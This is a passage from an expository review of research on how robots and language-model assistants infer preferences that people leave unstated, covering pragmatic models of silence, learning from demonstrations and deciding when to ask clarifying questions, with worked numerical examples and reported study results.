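Frank and Goodman tested the model by showing people sets of objects and asking them to place bets. In one group, 206 people bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. In another, 263 people heard a word and bet on which object the speaker meant. The model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.98 in the first group and 0.99 in the second. The second correlation fell to 0.87 without the easy cases, where the model predicted 0 or 100. They also had to measure P(m) to make these predictions, so they asked a third group to bet on the object when the speaker had used an unknown word.

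The fit is impressive, but the participants knew every word the speaker could have used, whereas someone who asks for coffee could have added many other remarks. Goodman and Frank also acknowledge that real speakers are often egocentric and make mistakes. They describe RSA as a model of what listeners assume about speakers, and leave open how rational speakers are.

A more general version lets speakers save effort:

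P(u | m) is proportional to exp(α × U(u, m))

U(u, m) = log P_lit(m | u) − cost(u)

The meaning *m* can now be any fact, including a fact about what the speaker wants. P_lit is the probability a listener would assign to that fact if they took the words literally. Utterances that take more effort have a higher cost, and α (alpha) measures how reliably speakers choose the most useful utterance. With α at 1, no cost and equally likely objects, this reduces to the 2012 formula.

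### How much silence reveals

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that 30% of users care about keeping coffee away from the laptop, and that users who don't care never mention it. If 90% of the users who care would mention it, a silent user belongs either to the 3% who care and keep quiet or to the 70% who don't care. The probability that a silent user cares is:

0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) = 0.04

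If only 20% of the users who care would mention it, the result is:

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) = 0.26

The same silence almost rules out the concern in one case and barely changes its probability in the other. Silence is evidence that a feature is irrelevant only to the extent that the speaker would have mentioned it if it were relevant. Setting every unmentioned feature to zero in a relevance mask amounts to assuming that people always mention the features they care about.

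The difference can change what the robot should do. In the coffee example from the first section, going round the laptop gains 1.2 in reward if the owner cares about the laptop and loses 0.4 if the owner cares only about length. The detour is worthwhile on average if the probability that the owner cares about the laptop is above 0.25. At 0.26 the robot should still go round, and at 0.04 it should take the direct path. But if the owner's weight on closeness to the laptop might be −20 instead of −2, the threshold falls to 0.025, and the robot should go round at both probabilities. So when the possible damage is large, the robot should keep the feature even if the owner's silence makes it unlikely that they care about it.

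RSA can also suggest where the 90% or 20% might come from. Suppose that mentioning the laptop has a cost of 1, that staying silent is free and that α is 1. Let *q* be the probability that, in the speaker's opinion, the listener already gives to the concern. A speaker who cares then mentions it with probability:

e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + q)

If the speaker thinks the listener would never guess (q = 0.01), this is 97%. If the speaker thinks the listener almost certainly knows (q = 0.95), it is 28%. Silence is therefore strong evidence about concerns the speaker recognises as unusual and weak evidence about concerns the speaker thinks everyone shares. The strength of the evidence depends on the speaker's opinion of the listener, which may be wrong. An owner who overestimates the robot's common sense will leave out things the robot needed to be told.

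### Four kinds of omission

Sometimes a speaker mentions a concern but leaves out a detail such as its object, as in "Stay away". The speaker must have meant something but named none of the candidates, so not mentioning the laptop is no evidence that it doesn't matter. This omission is also easy to detect because the sentence is visibly incomplete.

Other concerns seem too obvious to state. Nearly everyone who asks a robot for coffee would want it to avoid reaching across a hot stove, but few would say so. Because people rarely mention the stove even when they care about it, their silence barely changes the robot's initial estimate of how likely it is to matter to them. A robot with good general knowledge would start with a high estimate and keep the feature, but one without that knowledge would start too low, and nothing in the instruction would correct the estimate.

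General knowledge does little to help a robot predict a personal concern, such as an owner's dislike of having hot drinks carried behind their chair. If the owner knows that this dislike is unusual, they will probably mention it, so the robot can take silence as a sign that they don't mind. But an owner who has felt this way for years may assume that everybody does and say nothing. The robot will then find out only if it watches how they behave or asks.

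Finally, the speaker may not have thought of the problem. An owner who has always carried their own coffee may never have considered that a robot could set the cup down on a stack of paper. Such an owner cannot mention it, so the probability in the calculation above stays at 0.3. Neither Grice's maxims nor RSA helps here, because both treat silence as a choice between things the speaker could have said. The owner may still object once they see it happen, like the person in the shorts-folding study who began to judge wrinkles only after the robot could fold.

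### Instructions and descriptions

What people leave out also depends on how much they expect the listener to do alone. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) studied this with a mushroom-picking game in *How to talk so AI will learn*. Each mushroom has a colour and a texture, and its value is the sum of the weights on those features. A guide who knows the weights can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red mushroom", or a description, such as "blue is worth −2".

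Their model changes the speaker's aim in RSA. Instead of trying to make the listener's beliefs more accurate, the speaker tries to increase the rewards that the listener will collect:

U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

U_present is the reward the listener can expect from the mushrooms in view, and U_future is the average reward from patches the speaker can't see. *H*, the horizon, is the number of choices the listener will make after hearing the utterance. The present patch gets all the weight when H = 1 and a quarter of it when H = 4.

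In one simulated mushroom patch, the best utterance at a short horizon pointed the listener to the spotted red mushroom. At a longer horizon, the best utterance warned about blue. At an even longer horizon, it described green, which made no difference in that patch but mattered most elsewhere. A speaker with a short horizon therefore has good reason to leave out the feature that matters most for later choices.

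Sumers and colleagues then asked people to advise tourists, each of whom would visit one visible patch and zero, one or three unknown ones. The 99 participants who passed the checks produced 2,772 utterances. They preferred instructions when the tourist would visit only the visible patch and descriptions otherwise, as the model predicts. Almost all of them (96) used both instructions and descriptions.

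The researchers also compared ways of interpreting these utterances. A listener who took them literally earned an average of 0.79 per choice in new patches. A listener who assumed a short horizon earned 0.83, and one who assumed a long horizon earned 0.91. A listener who inferred both the speaker's horizon and the feature weights earned 0.94. The improvement over the literal listener came mainly from instructions, which the literal listener could use only when the named mushroom was available.

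A household robot should therefore infer little about other situations from what an instruction about the present moment leaves out. An owner who says "Take the cup round the left side" may not mention the laptop because they are thinking only of this one trip. An owner who says "I don't like cups near electronics" more likely wants the robot to apply the preference on its own later.

The participants had an easier task than a robot's owner. They had learned the exact weights during training and chose their utterances from drop-down menus, which offered 16 descriptions covering four features. They therefore could not forget a relevant feature or find it too awkward to express. The experiment shows that people choose sensibly between instructions and descriptions, but it provides no evidence about how often they forget a concern.

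### Filling the gaps from context

If the listener can see what the speaker is doing, many incomplete instructions become clear. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS on this idea. It assumes that the human has a goal and a plan for both of them to reach it. At each step, the human speaks with a fixed probability. When they speak, they mention a random selection of the plan's important actions, up to a small maximum, and a language model estimates how likely they would be to put that selection into the words that CLIPS heard. The assistant combines words and actions:

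P(goal | actions, words) is proportional to P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal)

CLIPS then acts to minimize the expected cost of reaching the goal. Because the selection is random, it doesn't treat an unmentioned action as unwanted.

CLIPS infers the human's plan only from what the human does and says. If the assistant also treated its own actions as evidence, it could infer from its inactivity so far that the human had chosen a goal that needed no help.

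Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with locked doors, coloured keys and gems. In one, the human asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS fetches both. In another, the human asks CLIPS to unlock a red door, but there are two. The request doesn't make clear which gem the human wants, so CLIPS opens the door that leads to both likely ones. In a separate set of 25 household problems, the human puts three plates on a table and asks for forks and knives. The assistant has to infer that it should bring three of each.

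In the puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 using only the words and 0.31 using only the actions. It also chose nearly all the right ways to help, with precision and recall of 0.97. The better of two literal interpreters scored 0.65 for precision and 0.54 for recall. A hundred people who saw the same kind of information scored 0.83 and 0.85. OpenAI's GPT-4V, a 2023 model that handles images, scored below 0.4 on both, though current models may do far better.

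CLIPS can infer the second key because the human's goal is impossible without it. It can't infer a preference about how to reach the goal, such as keeping coffee away from the laptop, in the same way, because the goal can be reached even if the preference is ignored. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the method could also model uncertainty about the human's costs, but someone would have to include closeness to laptops among the possible costs. They designed the instructions themselves, based on what people did in exploratory studies, so the success rates may not carry over to ordinary speech.

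### When context runs out

*Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu et al., 2024) gives two reasons why instructions are incomplete. Speakers assume that listeners have relevant background knowledge, and they give up some accuracy to save effort. In the paper's main example, someone who has been putting books into a box asks, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" The person's earlier actions suggest that they want a book.

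The researchers used HandMeThat, a text-based household benchmark with four levels of difficulty. The first level has no ambiguity. At the second, the person's earlier actions are enough to show what they want. The third also requires reasoning about their choice of words. If the only coat in the room is on the sofa and there are books everywhere, a request for something "from the sofa" suggests a book, because someone who wanted the coat could have just asked for it. At the fourth level, the available information isn't enough to identify what the person wants. For instance, any fruit would complete a picnic, but the person may want an apple.

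The FISER method first predicts what the person wants the robot to do, then plans the robot's actions. The table shows the success rates of people, a small neural network trained on the benchmark with FISER, and GPT-4 Turbo prompted to follow the same steps.

| What settles the meaning | People | Trained network | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction alone | 100% | 89% | 80% |
| Earlier actions | 80% | 74% | 36% |
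| Earlier actions and choice of words | 40% | 52% | 18% |
| Nothing available | 30% | 43% | 17% |

People did well when earlier actions supplied the missing object, but they failed most of the time at the two hardest levels. The trained network did better than people at those levels, and reached 51% at the fourth level when it also predicted the person's wider plan. The preferences weren't in the scene, and Wan and colleagues explain that the network had learned what the benchmark's simulated people were likely to want. A household robot could gain the same advantage from long experience with one owner, but it wouldn't have that advantage on its first day.

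GPT-4 Turbo had plenty of general knowledge but sometimes misapplied it. When a person was making soup, it fetched a radish because some soups contain radish, although this was not among the benchmark's goals. An actual cook might have been pleased, but the example shows how a model can fill a gap with something plausible that the person didn't have in mind. A program wrote HandMeThat's instructions by trading off information against effort, so these results measure how well listeners cope with that kind of omission, not how often people produce it.

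### Do people talk to machines in the same way?

All this reasoning relies on expectations from human conversation, and people may speak differently to a machine. They could say more because they don't trust it to understand, or less because they make less effort to take its perspective. Fitting one's words to the listener is called *audience design*, and according to *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (2025), people do this with computers too, based on what they think the computer knows and can do.

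There is some evidence for both possibilities. In *Exploring Large Language Models to Facilitate Variable Autonomy for Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), participants who instructed simulated robots compared it to talking to young children and felt they had to be very specific. If people speak this way, they mention more of what matters, and the robot can infer more from what they leave unsaid. But *IJHCS article published!* (2023), which announces a study of how people refer to things when talking to computers, reports that users who see the computer more as a tool behave more egocentrically. Such users would leave out things the machine needs to know.

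Larger studies of chatbots mostly measure style. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) used a language model to rate customers' messages to human agents and to chatbots. Messages to humans scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how informative or explicit they were. This suggests that people are less polite to chatbots but give them about as much information. However, the ratings were based only on what customers wrote, so they can't show whether customers left out something they cared about. The researchers couldn't release the data for others to check.

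Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how much people adopt the wording of whoever they are talking to. For each type of word, she took the probability that someone uses it when replying to a message that contains it, and subtracted their usual rate of using it. ChatGPT users averaged 0.035 for small grammatical words such as pronouns and prepositions, compared with 0.02 to 0.036 for people talking to each other. Blevins suggests that once a machine is fluent enough, the unconscious habits of conversation take over. If so, people may also leave things out as they would with another person, including things that a friend would know and the machine doesn't. Her data don't test this, because they measure the words people copy and not what people assume the machine knows.

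People don't reliably adjust what they say to suit the listener, even when the listener is human. *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication* discusses speakers who failed to take the listener's perspective into account after being told what the listener needed. They may have been relying on the listener to object if something was missing. A robot that carries out an incomplete instruction without comment removes that safeguard.

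Longer instructions aren't necessarily more complete. *Consequences and Factors of Stylistic Differences in Human-Robot Dialogue* (2018) compares two ways of telling a robot to photograph its surroundings. One person used six words, "take pictures in all four directions", and left the robot to work out the steps. The other used 16 words to spell out the turns and pictures one by one, but forgot the picture facing west.

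## Recovering unstated features from demonstrations

Someone who doesn't mention a laptop in an instruction may still steer around it when they show the robot what to do. The demonstration reflects the unstated feature, but also incidental details of how the person moved. A language model's general knowledge can help distinguish the feature from these details.

### A difference the instruction can't explain

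LGA makes its mask from the instruction alone. For "Throw away the can", the mask keeps the can and the bin but leaves out a drill on the floor, so the policy can't learn to avoid the drill. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (PLGA; Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) extends LGA to deal with this.

Suppose a person guides the robot to the bin twice. The first time, a shirt lies on the floor and the robot walks straight across it. The second time, a drill lies in the same place and the person takes the robot around it. PLGA measures the distance between the two paths and, if it is more than 0.2, compares the masks that LGA made for the two scenes. Here the masks are identical, since both show only the can and the bin. A policy trained on them would have to produce two different paths from the same input, so the paths must differ because of something the masks leave out.

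PLGA then asks GPT-4 what that was. The prompt lists the objects that both scenes contain and the objects that only one contains, and adds that the user took a different path. GPT-4 replies with a few possible preferences and a confidence score for each, and the scores must add up to 1. For the drill and the shirt, it might give "avoid electronics" a score of 0.8, and "avoid sharp objects" and "avoid heavy objects" 0.1 each. (These scores are invented for illustration.)

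To decide whether GPT-4 is sure enough, PLGA computes the entropy of the scores:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero when one guess has all the probability and grows as the guesses become more equal. With natural logarithms, the scores above give 0.64. This is below the threshold of 1.0, so PLGA adopts "avoid electronics". Three equally likely guesses would give 1.10, and PLGA would ask the user to state the preference in words. Two equally likely guesses give only 0.69, so PLGA would pick one without asking, although it has an even chance of being wrong. (With base-2 logarithms they give exactly 1.0, which is just enough to trigger a question. Peng and colleagues don't specify the base.)

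Finally, PLGA rebuilds the mask. GPT-4 goes through the candidate objects again, this time with the preference given, and keeps the drill. It should also keep a laptop, even if no demonstration contained one.

Peng and colleagues tried this on a Spot robot. After training with the drill and the shirt, Spot avoided a laptop and walked across a pair of pants. They report that it completed its tasks consistently, but they don't give a success rate. They also report that most failures again came from software that couldn't name an object. The result fits "avoid electronics", but it fits "avoid hard objects" equally well, because drills and laptops are hard while shirts and pants are soft. Testing Spot with a wooden box, which is hard but not electronic, would have distinguished the two explanations.

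The prompt indicates that the paths differ but not how, so GPT-4 can't distinguish a person who went around the drill from one who went over to look at it. This barely affects the mask, since the drill is relevant either way, but it means PLGA can't recover a feature such as how much distance the person keeps. ALGAE, which compares the demonstration with the robot's own planned path, gives the language model both paths.

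People also vary their movements for reasons unrelated to their preferences. If someone takes a wide path because they were distracted, PLGA still prompts GPT-4 to name the preference that caused it, and the prompt doesn't offer "none" as an answer. A program gave the demonstrations in the simulated experiments, so those experiments didn't test how PLGA handles this kind of variation.

### Nine hidden preferences

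The simulated tests used VIMA, the tabletop from the LGA experiments, with 48 types of object and 17 colours and textures. Each of the three tasks (picking something up, putting something down and sweeping) had three hidden preferences. For example, a user who said "Bring me a tomato" wanted a ripe one, a user who said "Put down my mug" didn't want it on an iPad, laptop or phone, and a user who said "Sweep the food into the sink" wanted to avoid a hot stove.

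For each preference, the robot received 20 demonstrations. Ten showed what to do when the relevant feature was present, such as sweeping around a hot stove, and ten showed what to do when it was absent, such as sweeping straight across a cold one. Each scene also contained an unrelated object, such as a flower. Peng and colleagues compared PLGA with LGA and with a behavioural cloning policy given the instruction and the full image.

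PLGA tended to succeed more often than both, but the advantage was significant in only four of the nine scenarios, using one-sided tests. Peng and colleagues call this soft support and suggest more trials are needed because some results varied a lot. They tested each policy on five scenes, so each success added 20 percentage points to its score.

The experiments also guaranteed the contrast that PLGA needs, because half of the demonstrations had the feature, half didn't, and little else changed between them. If an owner shows a robot the way to the bin three times and the drill is on the floor every time, the demonstrations lack that contrast.

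Some of the errors may come from the researchers' "true" lists and prompt. The list for the dry cereal bowl includes a bowl, a drying rack, a drying towel and a drying cloth, although the command was "Bring me a cereal bowl". The prompt that builds the mask still contains a question about *the target object*, as LGA's did, so a literal answer would leave out a knife even when GPT-4 has information that the user wants to avoid sharp things.

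### When the robot has to ask

GPT-4 can guess that people avoid hot stoves, but not what someone's favourite food is. To test the question step, Peng and colleagues made three tasks that depend on personal preferences: picking up a favourite food, putting food on a preferred dish and avoiding a particular kind of object while sweeping. GPT-4's guesses had significantly higher entropy for these three than for the nine general preferences (p = 0.005). The researchers chose the entropy threshold of 1.0 from the same comparison, so it may not suit other tasks.

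Twelve people then read short background stories, such as one about having guests over for dinner, and expressed their preferences both by writing a sentence for PLGA and by correcting GPT-4's list of relevant features for an interactive version of LGA. They found writing a sentence significantly less demanding, less frustrating and less rushed, but their ratings of the robot's performance didn't differ significantly (p = 0.14). Peng and colleagues found the lower effort unsurprising, since writing one sentence is easier than checking a long list.

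Peng and colleagues also treated each person's own list as the true answer and used it to generate the test scenes. Policies built from the sentences did significantly better than LGA, which had no help from the user. LGA did better than the other methods without user help, including a version of PLGA that relied on GPT-4's best guess, so guessing at a personal preference may be no better than ignoring it.

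Using people's own lists is better than having researchers decide what people want. But if someone forgot an object in both the sentence and the list, the test would count the omission as correct. About half the participants also worked through the list before writing their sentences, which may have reminded them of things they would otherwise have left out. Nobody gave a demonstration, so the study shows that an answer in words is useful once the robot has asked, but not that real behaviour would have led the robot to ask.

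### Completing "Stay away"

PLGA works even when the instruction sounds complete. Other methods start from an instruction that is clearly incomplete and use the demonstration to supply what is missing. An early example is *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks* (2022), which trained a policy on both. In one test, the instruction specified the container but not which side of the tray the object was on, while the demonstration showed the object but left the container unclear, so the policy needed both to identify the task. It did 3% better than a policy that had only the demonstration.

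Masked IRL has a similar step before it makes its masks. Hwang and colleagues give GPT-5 the incomplete instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. Each path is represented by 19 numbers at each of 21 moments, so GPT-5 has to infer from raw coordinates how the person's demonstration differs from the shortest path. It returns one or two completed instructions.

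Suppose the instruction is "Stay away". The shortest path passes 0.10 from the laptop and 0.60 from the person, while the demonstration passes 0.35 from the laptop and 0.55 from the person. Both paths are at the same height above the table. The demonstration increases only the distance to the laptop, so the right completion is "Stay away from the laptop". If the person had been standing just beyond the laptop, the same detour would have increased both distances. GPT-5 could then return one command for the laptop and another for the person, and Masked IRL would train on both, although the owner meant only one.

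The six preferences tested were to stay close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Some instructions left out the object, as in "Stay close", and others left out the relation, as in "Table". On average, 76.4% of GPT-5's replies were right. A random guess would be right a third of the time when the object is missing and half the time when the relation is missing. A reply counted as right if any of its commands matched the true one, but this made little difference because GPT-5 returned only 1.12 commands on average.

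### What completion does to the masks

Hwang and colleagues also checked the masks GPT-4o made from each kind of instruction against the correct masks. Precision is the share of selected numbers that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant numbers that GPT-4o selected.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 |
| Completed by GPT-5 | 0.705 | 0.882 |
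| Clear from the start | 0.789 | 1.000 |

Vague wording mainly led GPT-4o to include too many features. For "Stay away", it might keep the positions of the hand, the laptop and the person, plus the height of the table, which makes ten numbers. If the owner meant the laptop, six of them are relevant, so precision is 0.60 and recall is 1. Correctly completing the instruction removes the four irrelevant numbers. But if GPT-5 completes it with the person instead, the mask keeps the hand and the person and drops the laptop, and precision and recall both fall to 0.50.

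Completion therefore replaces many minor faults with a few serious ones. Hwang and colleagues say in a table caption that every measure improved, but recall fell from 0.910 to 0.882. The drop is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it may be due to chance, although wrong completions would be expected to lower recall. The masking loss reduces the harm from wrong completions.

With the completed instructions, all the methods tested learned better rewards for preferences that weren't in the training data. Masked IRL with completed instructions picked the better trajectory 21.4% more often than LC-RL, its counterpart without masks, did with ambiguous instructions. However, Hwang and colleagues ran the completion step five times and trained on the most accurate round. Choosing that round requires knowing what the users meant. A robot in a home wouldn't have that information, so its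 gain would probably be smaller.

Each simulated user in this test also cared about only one feature. Hwang and colleagues explain that leaving out several objects at once would have produced unnatural sentences. But if a real owner says "Stay away from the laptop" and also cares about the person, the sentence is already complete, so this step has nothing to fill in. The prompt also tells GPT-5 to keep to the original wording, which prevents it from adding a second concern it infers from the demonstration.

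### Naming a preference from a few examples

*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can name a preference that no instruction mentions. Its simulated households have 290 preferences, such as washing fruit before cutting it. The model sees three demonstrations from different tasks and rooms. It then gets an instruction such as "prepare an apple" in a new room and must state the preference that applies.

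The main tests covered preferences about how to handle or store things and preferences about the order of steps. GPT-5.5 read an exact log of the actions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro watched video. The table shows how often each named the right preference:

| Model and kind of preference | No demonstrations | Three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, handling and storage | 82.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.5, order of steps | 18.7% | 78.0% |
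| Gemini 3.1 Pro, handling and storage | 31.9% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, order of steps | 14.3% | 52.1% |

GPT-5.5 could guess most storage preferences without seeing any behaviour, which suggests that many of them were conventional. It could rarely guess the order people like to do things in, and the demonstrations helped most with these preferences. The gap between the two models probably reflects the difficulty of interpreting video, though the models themselves also differ.

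Putting the preference into words before planning also helped. For handling and storage, GPT-5.5's plans averaged 6.1 edits from the correct sequence of actions when it planned directly from the demonstrations. This fell to 2.4 when it stated the preference first, and to 0.1 when it was told the true preference. GPT-5.5 could therefore act almost perfectly on a preference it was given, and most of its errors came from inferring the preference. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the data are synthetic and that they gave the models the relevant demonstrations, which a household robot would have to find among everything it had seen.

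### When behaviour shows nothing

A demonstration reveals a person's concern only if it matters in that scene and the person acts on it. If a laptop is in a far corner and every path stays equally far from it, it contributes the same amount to the reward of each path. In the maximum-entropy formula, that contribution multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by the same number, so it cancels. The laptop's owner will then behave the same way whether they care a great deal about protecting it or not at all.

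The second condition fails when people don't attend to everything at once. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes a laptop at varying distances although they do want to protect it. To represent this, they give each feature its own attention level, β:

P(τ) is proportional to exp(β₁w₁φ₁(τ) + β₂w₂φ₂(τ) + …)

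The demonstrations depend only on the product of the attention level β and the feature's weight. A weight of −2 with an attention level of 0.1 produces the same behaviour as a weight of −0.2 with full attention. If the attention level is zero, every weight fits equally well. More demonstrations of the same kind can't show whether the person overlooked the feature or doesn't care about it. As Merker and colleagues point out in *Asking Smarter Questions*, a robot that fits its weights to these demonstrations inherits their errors.

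This also complicates PLGA's inference, which treats a difference between two demonstrations as a sign of a preference. Merker and colleagues instead treat wide variation in a feature as a sign that the person wasn't controlling it. Both can be right, because a preference makes the path change with something in the scene, such as the drill, while inattention makes it vary at random. Telling the two apart requires several demonstrations with the drill and several without, but PLGA compares only one pair at a time.

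Demonstrations are therefore most useful for revealing habits that people don't think to mention. For example, an owner who assumes that everyone dislikes having hot drinks carried behind their chair will probably carry the cup around the front. Demonstrations are of little use for a problem the owner has never thought of, such as a cup set down on a stack of paper, because the owner has no reason to avoid it.

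People may fail to demonstrate a goal even when they know it matters. Merker and colleagues told 12 participants to keep a mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people, and reminded them before each round. The participants then moved a real robot arm by hand to supplement earlier demonstrations that had neglected one of these goals. Without further guidance, their demonstrations lowered the learned reward's score by an average of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the robot named the neglected feature before they demonstrated, the score rose by 0.021. Much of that gain came from giving the new demonstrations more influence over the named feature's weight. When the researchers treated all the demonstrations alike, the score fell by 0.017 even with the feature named.

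## Asking questions to settle which features matter

If neither the instruction nor the demonstrations show whether a feature matters, the robot can ask. PLGA does this when GPT-4's guesses about a preference are spread too evenly. But the robot also needs a way to choose its question and to decide whether the answer is worth the interruption.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the owner says "Be careful", and the robot thinks it equally likely that they mean the laptop, the phone, the person at the table or the rug. With base-2 logarithms, entropy comes in bits, and four equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 2 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy afterwards:

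EIG(q) = H(before) − sum over answers y of P(y) × H(after y)

"Do you mean one of the devices?" splits the four possibilities into two pairs. Either answer leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, down from 2, so the question gains 1 bit. "Do you mean the laptop?" separates one possibility from the other three. A yes, with probability 1/4, leaves no uncertainty. A no, with probability 3/4, leaves three possibilities, or 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so this question gains only 0.81 bits.

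These figures assume that the owner always answers correctly. If they answer the question about devices wrongly 10% of the time, the gain falls from 1 bit to 0.53. If they answer at random, the gain falls to zero, even though the robot is still just as unsure about what they will say.

The formula also includes only the possibilities on the robot's list. An owner who is worried about a stack of paper, which isn't on the list, will truthfully say no when asked if they mean one of the devices, and the robot will conclude that they mean the person or the rug.

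Bits don't measure how much reward a mistake would lose. In the coffee example, going round the laptop gains 1.2 in reward if the owner cares about the laptop and loses 0.4 if they don't. The table compares the robot's average reward when it makes its best choice without asking to its average reward after a truthful answer, with the direct path counted as zero. In the last row, the weight the owner may place on closeness is −20 instead of −2, so going round gains 15.6 if they care about the laptop.

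| Probability that the owner cares | Possible weight | Without asking | After asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | −2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.26 | −2 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 0.04 | −20 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The first and last rows have the same entropy, 0.24 bits, but the question is worth eight times as much in the last. If interrupting the owner carries a penalty of 0.1, the robot should ask in the second and third cases but not in the first.

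### Having a language model interview the user

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) expresses the same trade-off as minimising α times the person's effort plus β times the mismatch between the model's decisions and the person's own. Its method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), prompts GPT-4 to ask the most informative question given the conversation so far, without calculating either term.

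"Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models" tested yes/no questions, open-ended questions and invented examples for the user to judge. The study had 388 participants and covered three domains: choosing online articles, deciding when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which strings look like valid email addresses. Each person spent up to five minutes answering questions, labelling existing articles or writing a prompt that described their preferences. They then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgments from their earlier responses.

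Li and colleagues mainly measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to each person's actual answer, and how quickly this rose during the five minutes. They report that questions beat user-written prompts in 7 of 10 settings, although three kinds of question in three domains make only nine settings. Yes/no questions beat prompts in all three domains, but the difference wasn't significant in the loaf of bread domain. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a prompt, and often less demanding.

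The prompts had two faults that matter for any system that takes its features from an instruction. First, people overestimated how complete their prompts were. Those who described their taste in articles rated their prompts' coverage at 5.3 out of 7 on average, but only 3.9 after seeing the test cases. Second, people stated rules they didn't hold. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". In the email domain, GPT-4 made slightly worse predictions with people's prompts than with no information about those people, though this could be noise.

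### Separating the features from the questions

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) presents OPEN, a system in which GPT-4 names the features and a Bayesian model picks the questions by expected information gain.

For news recommendation, GPT-4 lists ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. The Bayesian model gives each feature's weight a prior centered on zero, which is wide for features near the top of the ranking and very narrow for those near the bottom. It represents its distribution over weights as a collection of possible users, each with their own weights.

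Each question compares two imaginary articles with two features each. Ten features form 45 pairs, which give 990 possible comparisons. OPEN picks the comparison with the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 turns it into an ordinary question with an example article on each side. After the user answers, OPEN uses the Bradley–Terry formula to give more weight to the possible users who would have made that choice.

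A comparison is useful when different possible users would answer it differently. If half of them love science and half love politics, asking the user to choose between those topics is informative. Asking about cookery and sport reveals nothing if all of them are indifferent between the two, even though the answer is just as hard to predict.

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles, with about 40 people for each method. OPEN's questions led to better predictions of people's choices than comparisons that GPT-4 chose by itself. Given the same answers, the linear model also predicted those choices better than GPT-4 did from reading the conversation. People's own rankings of the ten features predicted their choices poorly, which suggests that people can say which features matter more easily than they can say how much each one matters.

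GPT-4's open-ended questions did far better than either kind of comparison when GPT-4 also made the predictions, though OPEN as a whole did better still. An open question lets people mention something that isn't on the list, while OPEN's ten features stay fixed. The ranking can also cause trouble, because someone who loves a topic that GPT-4 ranked last would have to overcome a starting belief that its weight is close to zero. Handa and colleagues suggest looking for new features when the model's uncertainty grows, but they didn't build this.

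### Knowing when to ask

OPEN asks questions until its time runs out, but a household robot should ask only when it needs to. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a system called KnowNo. The paper's example is a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

In KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives each option's letter serves as a confidence score. These scores may be badly calibrated, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns them into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one.

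Suppose the user wants the robot to succeed 85% of the time and has 400 labelled example scenarios. For each scenario, KnowNo computes a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct action. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the 341st, because 0.85 × 401 rounds up to 341. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 0.2. If the model's confidence is 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.30 for the metal one, the robot keeps both and asks the user. If the confidences are 0.75 and 0.15, it keeps only the plastic bowl and proceeds without asking.

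The guarantee holds because a new scenario of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its error is among the smallest 341 at least 85% of the time. (Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold so that the guarantee also covers repeated use of one set of examples.) The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the language model, because a worse model asks for help more often. In an office kitchen, KnowNo with Google's PaLM 2 chose the right plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. PaLM 2 without help chose correctly in 62%. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo did equally well in tests without the physical robot but asked for help 86% of the time.

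When a robot doesn't know a person's preferences, it can end up asking questions in almost every trial. In a food-sorting task where the model knew only some of the person's tastes, a robot using KnowNo asked at least once in 92% of trials to reach a 75% target success rate. It asked even more with simpler methods of turning the same confidence scores into sets of candidate actions.

The guarantee also assumes that people answer truthfully and that new scenarios resemble the labelled ones. More importantly for the coffee robot, KnowNo asks about actions instead of features. If the owner asks for a coffee and there is one cup and one desk, the only plausible action is to carry the cup to the desk, so the robot would not ask about the laptop unless its options included different routes. When the owner picks the plastic bowl, the robot learns which bowl to use but doesn't learn why the owner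 chose it.

### Do current models ask?

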